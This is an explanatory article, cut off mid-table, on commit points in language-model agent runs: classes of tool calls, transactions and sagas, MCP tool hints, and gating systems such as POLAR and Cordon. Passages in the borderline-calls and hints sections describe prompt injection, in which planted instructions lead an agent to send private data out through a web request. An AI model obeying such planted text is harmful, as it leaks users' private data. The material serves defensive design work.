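# Commit points in language-model agent runs: the steps before writes, payments and deletions

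## What a commit point is

A commit point is the moment just before an action by a language-model agent changes something outside the agent, when a person or a piece of software can still stop it. The action might be a database update, a payment, an email or the deletion of a file. A mistake caught before that moment wastes only some computing time, but afterward somebody has to reverse it, make up for it or live with it. People who build and test agents care about these moments because they cannot check everything. A run may have dozens of steps, and a customer who had to approve every one would gain little from using the agent.

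*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a language-model system that carries out a plan of several steps with observable side effects, such as writing files or sending messages. This is the sense that matters for commit points. The model itself only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format for software to do something, such as look up an order or issue a refund. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next message or call, and the loop continues until the task is over.

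An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of messages, calls and results. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trajectories of current agents typically last 30 to 80 turns for a customer-service task and 50 to 100 for everyday services such as food delivery, counting every message from the agent, the user and the tools.

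### Context and world state

A step in a trajectory can change the agent's context, the state of the world, or both. The context is the instructions, conversation and tool results that the model uses to write the next step. The state of the world includes files, customer records, bank balances and other people's inboxes. Zhai and colleagues base their theory on the difference between the two. Software can always delete the latest entries from the context, and the model then continues as though they had never been there, with only the time and computation lost. The state of the world can be only partly restored. One call can delete a file that another call created, but no call can undo an email that someone has already read.

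A read-only call, such as a search or a lookup, changes only the context. A write is any call that changes state outside the context.

Wang and colleagues built a working system around this line. A small, cheap model drafts the steps of a task and runs its read-only calls immediately, but the software holds the first write until a much larger model has reviewed the draft. They tested it on *τ²-Bench*, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's written policy. On the retail tasks, the pair of models succeeded in 87.7% of runs, against 88.6% for the large model alone, and took a little over half as long. They reason that a wrong read can be fixed by deleting it from the history, whereas editing the history can't undo a change to a record. They are right, but somebody has to notice that a read was wrong before deleting it, and in the example further down nobody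 does.

### Commit and abort in databases

"Commit" comes from database engineering. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the underlying idea to contract law, where two parties can negotiate for as long as they like until a signature binds them both. Similarly, a database program groups several changes, such as a debit to one account and a credit to another, into a transaction, and the changes are provisional until the transaction commits. The system keeps a log of the old values, and if anything goes wrong before the commit, it aborts the transaction and restores them. After the commit, the changes survive even a crash.

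Gray saw that some actions do not fit this scheme. A system can undo "protected" actions, such as ordinary database updates, but not "real" ones, such as his examples of operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings. His rule was to log real actions and carry them out only after the transaction had committed.

Most agents have no boundary around the whole task at which everything commits or rolls back together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software that runs agents treats each tool request as an independent operation. It checks or approves the request, executes it directly and passes the result to the model. The closest database equivalent is autocommit mode, where each statement is its own transaction and becomes permanent as soon as it runs. If the ninth step of an agent's task fails, the seventh step has already taken effect.

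Saving the agent's progress does not solve this. Many frameworks store checkpoints, and Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, point out that restoring one brings back the agent's memory but leaves the email sent and the booking made. (Zhai and colleagues do write that current agents treat execution as "a transaction". They mean only that the user hands over a request and gets no say until the end, which is a complaint about interaction and has nothing to do with rollback.)

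Several research groups want to give agents the missing boundary. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes to treat an entire task as one transaction that commits only if the run meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or offsets its effects. Chen and colleagues' prototype makes local changes in a shadow copy and keeps outgoing messages in an outbox until a check of the whole task passes. They say that an effect commits when it becomes durable or visible to outsiders and automatic rollback can no longer undo it. An email in the outbox therefore commits when the software releases it, which may be long after the model asked to send it. An ordinary agent has no such delay, and the commit point comes just before the call runs.

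### Compensation and the saga

A transaction around the whole task is hard to arrange when the task involves other organisations. Gray's example was a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel for one customer. The customer thinks of the trip as a single transaction, but each company treats its booking as a completed sale. If the customer cancels, the travel agent cannot abort those sales unilaterally and has to run another transaction with each company to cancel the reservation. Gray called these compensating transactions. Where none exists, he suggested that the system might just send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this".

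In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed the idea into a pattern they called a saga. A saga is a chain of small transactions, T1, T2, T3 and so on, each of which commits on its own. Each has a compensating transaction, C1, C2, C3 and so on, that offsets its effect. If T4 fails, the system runs C3, then C2, then C1. This avoids keeping every change provisional for days, but other people can see the effects of T1, and act on them, well before the saga finishes. Compensation also doesn't erase the original action. A refunded charge still appears on the statement, and a mistaken email is still in the recipient's inbox after a correction is sent.

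Mohammadi and colleagues show how much reversibility can vary within a single task. Their agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and the email can't be taken back. A saga that compensates after a failure can therefore undo the bookings, at some cost, but not the email, which the software would have had to hold back.

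### A refund that goes wrong

The following example is invented, but its rules come from the retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) and its predecessor, *τ-bench* (2024). Before any update, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. A refund may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card that the customer already has. A delivered order allows only one return or exchange. For simplicity, the shop in this example pays the refund as soon as the call runs.

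A customer writes in, giving her email address. She has moved and wants her new address on her profile. She also wants to swap a rain jacket for a larger size and get a refund for a headlamp that arrived broken. She has bought the same headlamp twice, in January for $60 on her credit card (order 7145) and in March for $45 from a gift card (order 7188). Only the March one is broken.

| Step | What the agent does | Kind of step | Commit point just before it? |
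|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the customer's account by email address | Read | |
| 2 | Opens her profile, which lists a credit card, a gift card and orders 7102, 7145 and 7188 | Read | |
| 3 | Opens order 7102 and finds the jacket | Read | |
| 4 | Opens order 7145, finds a headlamp and looks no further (the planted error) | Read | |
| 5 | Opens the jacket's product page; the larger size is in stock at the same price | Read | |
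| 6 | Repeats the new address and asks for confirmation; she says yes | Message to the user | |
| 7 | Changes the address on her profile | Reversible write | Yes |
| 8 | Describes the exchange and asks for confirmation; she says yes | Message to the user | |
| 9 | Submits the exchange on order 7102 | External commitment | Yes |
| 10 | Offers to return the headlamp in order 7145 and refund the original payment method; she says yes | Message to the user | |
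| 11 | Submits the return on order 7145, and $60 goes to her credit card | External commitment | Yes |
| 12 | Tells her that all three requests are complete | Message to the user | |

Three of the twelve steps are writes, so the run has three commit points. The address change at step 7 is a reversible write, because a later call can put the old address back exactly. Steps 9 and 11 are external commitments, writes that reach other people or move money. Each triggers an email to the customer and uses up the one return or exchange that the order allows. (A fuller sorting of calls also needs a place for deletions with no backup, which this shop's agent has no means of making.)

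The agent makes its mistake at step 4. It has now found a jacket and a headlamp, so it stops looking and never opens order 7188. The record it retrieves is accurate, the call changes nothing, and for the next six steps the agent could correct the mistake with one more lookup. The address change and the exchange both go through correctly. The customer has a chance to object at step 10, but the message identifies the headlamp by an order number, which few people would recognize, and she says yes.

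The harm happens at step 11. She receives $60 instead of $45, on her card instead of her gift card, and gets an email with instructions for returning the lamp that works. The shop can compensate by asking her to ignore the email, taking back the $60 and crediting $45 to the gift card. It cannot restore the earlier state with a single call, because order 7145 allows only one return and that return has been used.

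*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a similar case from a *τ²-Bench* run. A customer wanted to return a $989.70 tablet and get the refund on a Mastercard. The agent had already opened the order record, which showed payment by gift card, so policy ruled out the Mastercard. The agent offered the Mastercard refund anyway, and the customer confirmed it. Nothing stopped the call until an automatic check, just before the write, compared the refund's destination with the order's payment record and blocked it. The customer then accepted a refund to the gift card.

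That check would not have helped the headlamp customer. Order 7145 belongs to her, the shop has delivered it, and the credit card is the one used to pay for it. By step 11, the agent's mistake looks like a proper refund. The evidence of the mistake is in order 7188, which the agent never opened.

### Decisive steps and origin steps

Two definitions help identify which step of a failed run went wrong. A decisive step is a step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The origin step is the earliest step at which the error that led to the failure entered the run.

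Researchers test whether a step was decisive by imagining it corrected, and sometimes by actually correcting it and rerunning the system. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues take a failed trajectory, keep everything before step t, replace the mistaken action at t with a correct one and let the later steps follow from it. If the altered run succeeds, the error at t was decisive. *ReCast* (2026) describes the test as running the system again from that point. A run can contain several decisive errors, and both papers then take the earliest as the cause. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) instead uses "decisive error" for the earliest step at which the responsible error appears, meaning the origin step.

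In the headlamp run, the error originates at step 4, but three steps are decisive. If the agent opens order 7188 at step 4, the rest goes well. If it names the right order at step 10, the customer confirms the right refund. At step 11, instead of submitting the return, it could still open the remaining order, find the second headlamp and ask her again. Steps 5 to 9 contain no mistake to correct, and by step 12 the money has gone. The commit point before step 11 is thus the last place where a correction can rescue the run, although the error occurred at step 4. A researcher who records the earliest decisive step will attribute this failure to a read, while one who looks for the first wrong change to the shop's records will attribute it to a write.

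Published findings differ in a similar way. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied customer-service runs in which writes made up only 14–18% of the steps. Too many or too few writes, compared with a successful run of the same task, predicted failure far more strongly than too many or too few reads. By contrast, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found that 81% of the decisive steps in 47 coding runs were reads and 6% were edits to the code. Reads made up 75% of all steps, however, so they were only slightly overrepresented among the decisive ones.

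The best places to put checks, or to inject faults when testing an agent, depend on whether the few writes in a run are also the steps that decide its outcome. If they are, a handful of commit points covers most of the deciding steps. If an earlier read usually decides the outcome, a check at the commit point can still prevent the damage, but only if it can recognise the mistake, which by then may look like an ordinary refund.

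## Four classes of tool call, from reading to deleting

The headlamp run contained reads, one reversible write and two external commitments. A fourth class of call, destructive deletion, removes data with no reliable way to restore it. Each class has a rule for how the agent should proceed and when a person should step in.

The agent can run a read-only call, such as looking up an order or opening a file, without asking. Before a reversible write, such as changing an address or moving an event in the user's own calendar, it should save the current value so that the change can be undone. Before an external commitment, such as an email, an order or a refund, it should describe the action and wait for approval. It should not send the commitment again just because it got no reply. Before a destructive deletion, it should save a copy if it can, which makes the deletion a reversible write. If it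 can't, it should ask first.

These rules are a minimum. The shop in the headlamp example also requires a yes before an address change.

### Two published schemes

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) classify tools differently in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop for training and testing small models, in which each tool has one of four declared effects and each effect comes with one rule. A pure tool computes an answer from its arguments alone, such as the date of "next Friday", and the agent doesn't need to call it when it already knows the answer. A read tool reads stored state, and the agent should not repeat a read unless a write has come in between. A write tool changes stored state in a way that someone can correct later, and the agent should read a record before writing to it. A destructive tool makes a change that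 nobody can take back, because it deletes data, reaches people or moves money, and the agent must propose the call and wait for the user's confirmation.

Zhai and colleagues sort tool calls by what it would take to undo them. Calls they term "idempotent" do not change the world, and reversible calls have an exact inverse. A compensable call has no inverse, but a later action can leave things in an acceptable state. A call is irreversible if no such action exists or if it would cost too much.

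| Class | Examples | Rule of conduct | Kovalenko and Redchych | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Search orders, open a file | Run freely | Pure or read | Idempotent |
| Reversible write | Change an address, move a private event | Read and keep the old value first | Write | Reversible |
| External commitment | Send an email, place an order, pay a refund | Describe it and wait for a yes; do not resend blindly | Destructive | Compensable, or irreversible once a payment has settled |
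| Destructive deletion | Delete the only copy of a file | Save a copy, or else describe it and wait for a yes | Destructive | Irreversible |

The clearest disagreement is over email. Kovalenko and Redchych class a sent email as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though sending it only adds a message to the mailbox. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Each classification suits its purpose. Kovalenko and Redchych want to know whether the agent needs permission, while Zhai and colleagues want to know how much work it takes to change course when the user revises a request halfway through. The first question matters more for placing checks, since being able to send a correction is a poor reason to let a mistaken email go out.

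Kovalenko and Redchych can put emails and deletions in one class because they apply the same rule to both. The four classes separate them because the remedies differ. A backup can restore a deleted file but can't undo a sent email. Retries also have different effects, since deleting a file again does no further harm, while an email sent again reaches the recipient twice.

### What "idempotent" usually means

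Zhai and colleagues' term for read-only calls, "idempotent", is misleading. MDN's *Idempotent*, an entry in Mozilla's reference work for web developers, defines a web request as idempotent if making it several times has the same intended effect on the server as making it once. Requests to delete something or to replace it with a given value are idempotent in this sense, although both change the server. The usual web term for a read-only request is "safe", and MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* gives deletion as an example of a request that is idempotent but not safe.

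Zhai and colleagues' formula for the class has the same problem. They write exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a), which means that running action a twice is equivalent to running it once. Deleting a file and cancelling an order both satisfy this equation. Their definition in words, that the action does not modify the state of the world, identifies reads correctly. In symbols it would be exec(a) ≡ id, where id is the operation that changes nothing. An engineer who relied on the published equation could classify deletions as calls that never need undoing.

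### When a write is really reversible

The term "reversible" also needs a careful definition. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of all changes may satisfy only the first condition.

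They tested several supposedly reversible calls on small local examples. In one, an agent edited a file, a colleague edited it afterward, and the software then restored the saved copy. This returned the file to its exact starting contents but erased the colleague's work. A more careful procedure merged the two versions when the edits were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. A reversible write can therefore stop being reversible once someone builds on it.

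Databases and version control produced smaller surprises. Creating a certain kind of table in SQLite, a common database program, and then dropping it leaves behind an empty internal table. Undoing a commit in Git, the standard version-control tool, failed to restore everything when the commit had completed a pending merge. Chen and colleagues found similar leftovers when they used Git to clean up after runs they had deliberately made fail. Its restore command left a median of 73 file differences, largely because Git does not touch files it isn't tracking. A more thorough clean-up removed those differences, but in 3 of 15 trials the task still could not resume because Git had not restored a file's permissions.

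People also disagree about which calls qualify. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 real tools and graded them on a five-level scale, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for tools whose effects are hardest to undo. R1 is for tools whose effects can be reversed exactly. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were more severe and 6 were milder. The sample contained all 31 tools that the registry had placed in R1, but the review assigned only two tools to that level. A single reviewer who is also an author can't settle which ratings were right, but R1 looks like the easiest level to assign too readily.

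### Local changes and outside effects

Chen and colleagues' transactional system for running agents, Cordon, instead classifies what a call produces. A result object is any value that a call returns or that the agent derives from a returned value, such as a file's contents or a summary of them. A mutation is a local write or deletion. An effect object makes something visible outside, such as a message, a network request or even the final answer to the user.

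Deletions therefore belong with ordinary writes. When an agent deletes a file under Cordon, the file is removed only from the shadow copy, and the agent's later reads behave as if it were gone. In one test, a cleanup command tried to delete many files in a folder where it had permission to work. Cordon had the full list of deletions before any real file was removed, and discarded them because they exceeded a set limit.

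Cordon cannot roll back effect objects this way, so it holds them in an outbox. Each entry contains its destination, its content, the earlier results used to create it, its approval status and a key to prevent it from being sent twice.

Cordon's protection covers only changes it can intercept. If a plugin writes to a database through a channel Cordon doesn't support, Cordon either blocks the call or records that it fell outside the protection. So whether a deletion counts as a reversible write or a destructive deletion can depend on the system that runs it.

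### Why one scale is not enough

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) argues that calls differ along at least five dimensions, which can't be reduced to one scale from reversible to irreversible. This is easy to miss in all these schemes, because their classes can be read as steps from harmless to dangerous.

A call is idempotent, in the usual sense, if it is safe to repeat, and invertible if another call can undo it. A call can have either property without the other. Deleting the only copy of a file is safe to repeat but impossible to undo, while creating a private calendar event is easy to undo but leaves two events if it runs twice. For this reason, Kovalenko and Redchych give each EffectWorld tool a separate idempotence flag. Cancelling an order is destructive but safe to repeat, while adding an item to a shopping cart is only a write but not safe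 to repeat.

Invertibility is a matter of degree. *POLAR* (2026), a system by Yunju Kang and colleagues that blocks hard-to-reverse calls, computes a reversibility score between 0 and 1 from the relation between a call and its possible remedy. If an exact inverse exists, the score is a base weight w taken from the tool's description. If only a lossy remedy exists, the score is w × (1 − loss), so a cancellation with a loss weight of 0.3 gives a score of 0.7w. If reversal is possible only within some limit, such as a deadline, the call scores w while the limit holds and 0 afterward. A call that permanently uses something up or has an external side effect scores 0.

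The third dimension is when an effect becomes visible outside and whether anyone can control that moment. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, and the €1,600 total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If the airline and the hotel offer price quotes, the agent can add up the total before buying anything. If they offer holds that expire, it can reserve both and release one. Either way, the agent learns of the problem before it commits to the non-refundable flight.

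A call is deterministic if it always has the same effect. A tool with a language model inside it may write a different message each time, so a retry can produce a second, different message instead of a duplicate. The last of the five properties is commutativity. Two calls commute if they give the same result in either order. Two calls that each add 1 to a counter commute, though neither is idempotent. Deleting a file and editing it do not commute. A label on a single tool can't record commutativity, because it is a property of pairs of calls and may also depend on the state of the world. For example, two withdrawals from a bank account can go through in either order only if the balance covers both.

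Trofimov and Novikov leave out how far an effect reaches, which also varies independently. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the harm an attacker could do through an agent's tools, lists reversibility and scope in separate columns. It treats creating a calendar event as reversible and deleting a file as irreversible. But an event with an outside participant can reach level 4 on its severity scale, while deleting a local file reaches only level 3.

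The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran into the same difficulty when it gathered about 140 experts to discuss how to classify agent tools. According to NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025, the participants proposed seven approaches and did not choose among them. One resulting grid sorts tools by access (read-only, constrained write or full write) and by environment (trusted or untrusted). The grid omits reversibility, which appears elsewhere as one of several questions about risk.

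The four classes are still useful because a gate has to take a definite action on each call. They work best as a first sort, with a separate note on whether the call is safe to repeat.

### Ten borderline calls

Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions settle most of the doubtful cases.

| Call | Class | Safe to repeat? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file after saving a copy | Reversible write | Yes | The agent can write the copy back itself |
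| Delete a file with no copy | Destructive deletion | Yes | Nothing is left to restore |
| Add a line to a file | Reversible write, if the agent can restore the old contents | No | Some agents can add text but not remove it |
| Create a calendar event for the user alone | Reversible write | No | Deleting the event restores the calendar |
| Create the same event with an outside guest | External commitment | No | The invitation reaches another person |
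| Place an order with an hour of free cancellation | External commitment | No | The shop has the order and the money |
| Cancel an order | External commitment | Yes | A refund moves money, and the item may sell out |
| Post a public message and plan to delete it | External commitment | No | People may read it first |
| Hold an airline seat for a day | Reversible write, just about | No | Release is free, but another buyer may have given up |
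| Fetch a web page whose address contains a customer's details | External commitment | Yes | The site's owner receives the details |

The first row depends on whether a copy exists and who can restore it. The copy must exist before the call runs, so a company that assumes without checking that last night's backup included the file does not meet the first condition. If only the IT department can restore the copy, the second condition fails, and the agent should treat the deletion as destructive.

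Adding a line to a file doesn't always fit any of the four classes. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* marks the operation as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi found 59 such calls in recorded runs, judged that 15 met their conditions for a private saved copy, and restored all 15 exactly in simulation. If an agent can't save a copy or remove text, the added line is permanent, even though adding it is neither a deletion nor a message to anyone. In that case, it is sensible to apply the rule for deletions and ask before adding the line.

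The table classes an order inside its cancellation window as an external commitment because money has moved and the shop may already be packing the box. This classification is the most open to disagreement, and *POLAR*'s formula would treat the order as fully reversible until the deadline. A check that runs ten minutes after the order can use the window to prevent most of the harm. The check before the order is still needed, because cancelling works only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

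The calendar rows are harder to classify because many systems send a notification whenever a record changes, and a strict reader could call every such change an external commitment. Waghmare and Sufi grade a call with an incidental notification by the change itself, and reserve the highest level for calls whose purpose is to deliver something to outsiders. This keeps the classes usable, but it can understate the effect of moving a meeting that twenty people plan to attend. In EffectWorld, moving an event is only a write, but if the task also requires emailing the attendees, the agent must ask before sending the email.

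Fetching the web page in the last row can leak private data, even though it looks like a plain read. An attacker who plants instructions in a document can get an agent to request an address that contains the data, which sends it out with the request. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs to see which calls various rules would have held for approval. In 29 of the runs, they could match a successful attack to a particular call. Holding every write would have stopped 18 of those calls. Also holding web requests to destinations not on an approved list, once the agent had read data, would have stopped all 29. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, this second rule would have required 1,904 approvals, nine more than holding writes alone.

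### The reversibility ratio

The calendar rows show one tool falling into two classes depending on its arguments. That is awkward for any measure that counts tools, including one that Zhai and colleagues propose. Their reversibility ratio, ρ, is the share of the tools available for a task that are read-only or reversible:

ρ = (read-only tools + reversible tools) / all tools

The paper then states that a run of n steps can be expected to contain at least (1 − ρ) × n compensable or irreversible actions, which have an unavoidable cost.

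This does not follow. Suppose an agent has ten tools, three of them costly, so that ρ is 0.7. The claim implies at least six costly calls in a run of 20, but an agent that looks things up 19 times and then issues one refund makes only one. The expected number of costly calls is n times the share of calls that go to costly tools. That share equals 1 − ρ only if the agent uses every tool equally often, and agents usually read far more than they act. Adding ten search tools that the agent never uses would lower the supposed minimum from six to three without changing the run.

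Zhai and colleagues' own benchmark contradicts the claim. In one scenario, an agent plans an event in 15 steps. At a ratio of 0.25, the formula requires 6.75 costly actions in the first nine steps and 11.25 in the whole plan. By design, the agent only searches or drafts in the first eight steps, and its first costly action is sending a proposal in the ninth. The whole plan contains seven costly actions: the proposal, four bookings or messages, and two payments.

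The claim also omits a condition of the result it is based on. In that result, a past action adds a penalty only when it conflicts with the user's revised request, so a booked venue adds no penalty if the user changes only the menu.

The ratio may still be useful as a warning. Zhai and colleagues changed the user's request partway through each task and had a language model score the outcome from 1 to 5. With their rollback method, the average score was 3.70 at a ratio of 1.0, 3.06 at 0.75, 2.84 at 0.5 and 2.92 at 0.25. Most of the drop came with the first costly tools, and adding more made little difference. This suggests that the outcome depends much more on whether the agent has done anything costly before the request changes than on how many costly tools it has.

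Counting tools can give a very different picture from counting calls. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 68% of the tools are read-only or exactly restorable and 21.5% are in the most severe level. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude model to classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The registry and the study use different definitions and cover different tools. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's study came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file many times, and the researchers could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Still, a list of tools alone would not have suggested a figure as low as eight calls in a thousand. A person could reasonably review that many if the software could identify them.

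## How software finds out what a given call will change

A gate can hold the few risky calls in a run only if software recognises them before they execute. The program that runs an agent often connects to tools that other companies wrote, and a tool's name doesn't guarantee what the tool does. Sometimes the tool's developer has declared its effects. Otherwise, software has to infer them from the call's arguments and the current records or, when the agent works by clicking, from what is on the screen.

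### What developers declare

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The client, the program that runs the agent, reads the list and calls a tool when the model requests one. Since March 2025, the server has also been able to attach four yes-or-no labels, called hints, to each tool. Model Context Protocol's reference page for programmers, *Class ToolAnnotations*, defines the hints, and a March 2026 blog post by the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) suggests how a client might use them.

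| Hint | Meaning if true | Value to assume if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | The tool may do more than add things | True | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | A repeat with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True | Distrust what the tool returns |

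The defaults are deliberately cautious. If a tool has no hints, the client should assume that the tool makes changes, may destroy data, is unsafe to call repeatedly and interacts with the outside world.

Programmers can easily leave this caution out of their code by mistake. According to a comment in *smg-mcp 2.2.0*, a client library written in Rust, a tool is "destructive" by default. But the function that creates a blank label uses Rust's automatic default, which sets all four of the label's values to false. The comment is therefore correct only if another part of the library fills in the right values.

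"Destructive" also has a different meaning here than in the four classes. The reference page contrasts destructive updates with purely additive ones. Read literally, this means a tool that sends email is not destructive, since it only adds a message, but a tool that changes an address may be, since it overwrites the old one. A client that asks for confirmation only when the destructive hint is true could ask before changing the address but not before sending the email. None of the four hints corresponds to an external commitment. The open-world hint would pick out the email tool, but the maintainers mostly suggest using it to decide how far to trust a tool's output.

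### Why the hints are only advice

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page dated 28 July, makes the hints optional and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. While the hints were still a proposal, one of the protocol's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore hints from untrusted servers. The final version lets each client decide how much weight to give the hints.

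A false read-only hint is the most dangerous kind because it turns off the confirmation that might have caught the problem. Developers also have the most reason to overuse this hint, since users dislike being interrupted. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest that a company could base policy on hints from its own servers and treat hints from a stranger's server as information only, but they concede that most clients treat any server the user installs as trusted.

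Even accurate hints are limited, because each describes one tool in isolation. A tool that searches email only reads data. But if the same agent can also read web pages and send messages, an attacker can plant instructions on a page that make the agent find private mail and send it out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". A client could block open-world tools once the agent has read private data, but it couldn't determine from any single tool's hints when to do so.

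In March, five proposals for new or related hints in the Model Context Protocol were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. An interest group for the protocol is now reviewing six proposals and considering whether servers should be able to issue hints while a tool is in use. Such hints would help with tools whose effect depends on the call, though the client would still have to trust the server.

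### How many tools carry a useful hint

Trofimov and Novikov counted the hints in use. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested the tool list from all 9,234 servers with a network address. A little over half returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. They did not call any of the tools, so the census records developers' declarations without checking them.

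Overall, 74.0% of the tools set at least one hint, but a single publisher supplies 45.0% of all the tools and sets all four hints on every one. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% set none.

Developers set a meaningful destructive hint on only 12.9% of tools, and they mark only 3.1% as able to do something destructive. Leaving out the dominant publisher barely changes these two figures. In total, developers set the hint to true or false on 65.8% of tools, but usually on tools that they also label read-only, where the hint has no meaning.

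About 3,000 tools declare a destructive operation, and about 25,500 have no hints. A client that follows the cautious defaults will treat both groups as potentially destructive, so it will flag more than eight times as many tools for missing hints as for a declared danger. A client that looks only for an explicit warning will stop almost no tools. The maintainers report that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, so the same unlabelled tool may prompt the user in one program and run silently in another.

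The 3.1% is also hard to interpret as a measure of danger. A far larger share of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are at its most severe level, but the registry is a different collection, and its count includes emails and payments, which a developer can truthfully declare non-destructive under MCP's definition.

### Tools whose effect depends on the arguments

To illustrate a different point, the specification page describes a tool named "execute_sql", which takes a region and a database query. No fixed label can accurately describe every call to this tool. One query lists yesterday's orders, another corrects a postcode, and a third deletes the whole table of orders. The only safe label is "destructive", but a client that respects it will ask permission for every lookup. A tool that runs shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, can have an even wider range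 of effects.

For tools with a narrower purpose, a declaration can refer to the arguments. In EffectWorld, the simulated office and shop built by Kovalenko and Redchych, each tool lists the resources it reads and writes as a pattern. The tool that updates a calendar event declares that it reads and writes the event whose number appears in the call. Software fills in the number and knows which record is about to change. If an argument is still unknown when the software analyses the call, it assumes that any event might be affected. (The model does not see these declarations by default, which matters for training.)

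A pattern of this kind can't describe a query, because a query is a small program. The client can try to parse the query and allow it if it only selects data. This works for most lookups, but in some databases a selection can call a stored function that writes. Similarly, a harmless-looking shell command can run a script whose contents don't appear in the call. It is safer to offer two tools, one of which connects through an account without write permission. The database then enforces that tool's read-only label, so a parsing mistake can't turn a lookup into a deletion. The MCP maintainers similarly say that guarantees in general belong in network controls, sandboxes and other hard limits.

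Software may not be able to tell what a call will change even after fully parsing it, because the effect can depend on the current records. For example, a query that deletes all unpaid orders may remove none or thousands.

### POLAR's search for a way back

Before the agent acts, *POLAR* uses the current state to check whether the action could be undone. A person first describes how each tool that writes data in a domain relates to other tools and to the records. The table gives POLAR's scoring rules for the five types of relation, where w is the author's weight for the relation.

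| Relation | Example from the airline tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool is an exact inverse | None | w |
| The tool can undo its own effect while a condition holds | Change the bags on a reservation | w, or 0 if the condition fails |
| A later action compensates, at a cost | Change flights and later pay the price difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| The call uses something up | Spend a single-use certificate | 0 |
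| The call has an outside effect | Email a certificate to a customer | 0 |

In the airline, no call exactly undoes another. A customer who cancels a flight can book it again, but the new booking gets a new reservation number, so rebooking does not fully restore the earlier state.

POLAR also keeps a picture of the current records, which it rebuilds at every turn from the database and the calls that have already run. It does not rely on the model's account of them. When the agent proposes one or more writes, the search works backward from the last. For each write, it looks for relations that offer a way back and checks their conditions against the current records. It then combines the steps into a candidate undo sequence, π, and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step u:

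φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

POLAR allows the writes if the score is at least 0.80. If the score is lower, or the search cannot find a complete sequence, POLAR blocks them and records the step that caused the problem.

Suppose an airline customer wants an extra bag and a later flight, and the agent proposes both changes together. The bag change has a weight of 0.99, and its condition is met. The flight change has a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 for the fare difference, so it scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855. The pair gets the lower score, 0.855, and passes. If the agent adds an emailed certificate to the proposal, that step scores 0 and POLAR blocks all three.

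These weights are invented, although 0.99 and 0.855 both occur among the scores of sequences that POLAR approved. In the actual runs, POLAR blocked flight changes more often than any other airline call because its search could not find a complete, permitted way to reverse them.

The undo sequence is only a hypothesis, because POLAR neither simulates the records as they would be after the write nor tries out the recovery. Its verdict also depends on someone describing every tool correctly. If that person lists a remedy for a tool but forgets that the tool also sends an email, POLAR can approve an irreversible call. Because the relations attach to named tools, POLAR can't search for an undo sequence for a general database or shell tool until someone splits the tool up or parses its commands into narrower operations.

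### POLAR against a model's judgment

A simpler gate would show the proposed call to a language model and ask whether it is reversible. *POLAR* includes a prompt of this kind, which asks for a one-word answer, but it comes from an earlier version and was not used for the main results. The critic used for those results, adapted from an earlier method named InferAct, normally makes two model calls for each proposed write and can read the run so far as well as the write itself.

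The researchers ran six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench*, with 150 attempts for each combination of model, domain and gate. The table shows the average reward, from 0 to 1, for three of the eighteen pairs of model and domain.

| Model and domain | No gate | Critic | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 0.351 | 0.393 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, airline | 0.660 | 0.527 | 0.541 |
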